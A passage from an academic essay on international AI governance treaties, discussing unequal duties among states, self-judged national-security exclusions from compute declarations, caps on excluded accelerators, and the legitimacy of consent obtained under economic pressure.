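Cullet rejects some critics' claim that unequal duties in environmental law should always be temporary, along with the claims that such duties help the wrong countries and harm environmental results. But Cullet is defending measures based on fairness between rich and poor countries. A privilege for the most powerful states has no such basis, so the case for a time limit on it is much stronger.

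Negotiators may accept all this and still fail to agree on a threshold. According to Rajamani's *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime*, states in the climate talks agreed that their responsibilities differ but agreed on little about the formula. An AI agreement would have one advantage, because its declarations would supply the figures for updating the categories every year.

### Whether a state may judge its own exclusions

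No leading power is likely to let an international agency decide which of its secrets deserve protection. But if a state alone judges its exclusions and never has to explain them, other parties cannot tell an honest exclusion from an evasion. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires a standard, information about whether someone has met it, and a way to penalize those who have not. The IAEA has none of these when the United States invokes its national security exclusion.

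An institution that withholds information has been compared to a used-car seller who refuses to let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer reasonably assumes something is wrong. A leading power with nothing to hide would have its own reason to accept some outside check, because its rivals would otherwise assume the worst.

A state may withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. Withdrawal is a much more drastic step than leaving a laboratory out of a declaration, and it seems odd that a state should have to explain only the first.

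Leading powers can fairly reply that explaining an exclusion might reveal the secret it protects. An AI agreement could instead limit the size of exclusions without requiring detailed reasons. Each state would decide which sites were sensitive, but it would tell the agency how many accelerators it was excluding and stay below a fixed total. The secret run in the numerical example needed 50 million accelerator-days. If each party could exclude no more than 100,000 accelerators, that run would take 500 days instead of 100. The limit would have to fall as training became more efficient. A state could still lie about the number, but this would breach the agreement, whereas unlimited exclusions would let it hide the run without lying.

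### Consent given under pressure

Many countries would have little choice about signing. If the leading powers and their allies supplied chips only to members, a country that made no chips would have to accept the terms or fall behind. Its consent would probably still be legally valid, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force but does not mention economic pressure.

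The moral value of such consent is more doubtful. Buchanan and Keohane say that consent generally has to be "substantially" voluntary before it can legitimise anything. They cite research on the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, which found that poor countries' consent was nominal because their alternatives were so unattractive. Countries that import chips would be in much the same position if an AI agreement threatened to cut off their supply.

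Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not result from a free and fair agreement. If an AI agreement prevented a catastrophe, a country that had joined reluctantly would still have good reason to support it. But the country's signature would not prove that the terms were fair. The leading powers would have to defend those terms by their results and with reasons the country could accept.

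They could also make consent more meaningful by involving other countries before the terms were settled. *Architecture Without an Architect* notes that most states have no direct part in the international discussion of AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes a multilateral review of how major decisions are made, to prevent a loss of trust. Similarly, Spain proposed in 1996 that the whole committee examine the protocols of states without comprehensive agreements. A similar step in an AI negotiation would let importers question the leaders' exemptions while those exemptions could still be changed.

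The United States could easily refuse a heavier duty than other countries have, so if it accepted one, they could mostly trust that it had consented freely. A chip importer that accepted lighter duties for the United States might have done so because it was unable to refuse. Leading powers that want to declare less than everyone else therefore have more to justify than countries that ask them to declare more.
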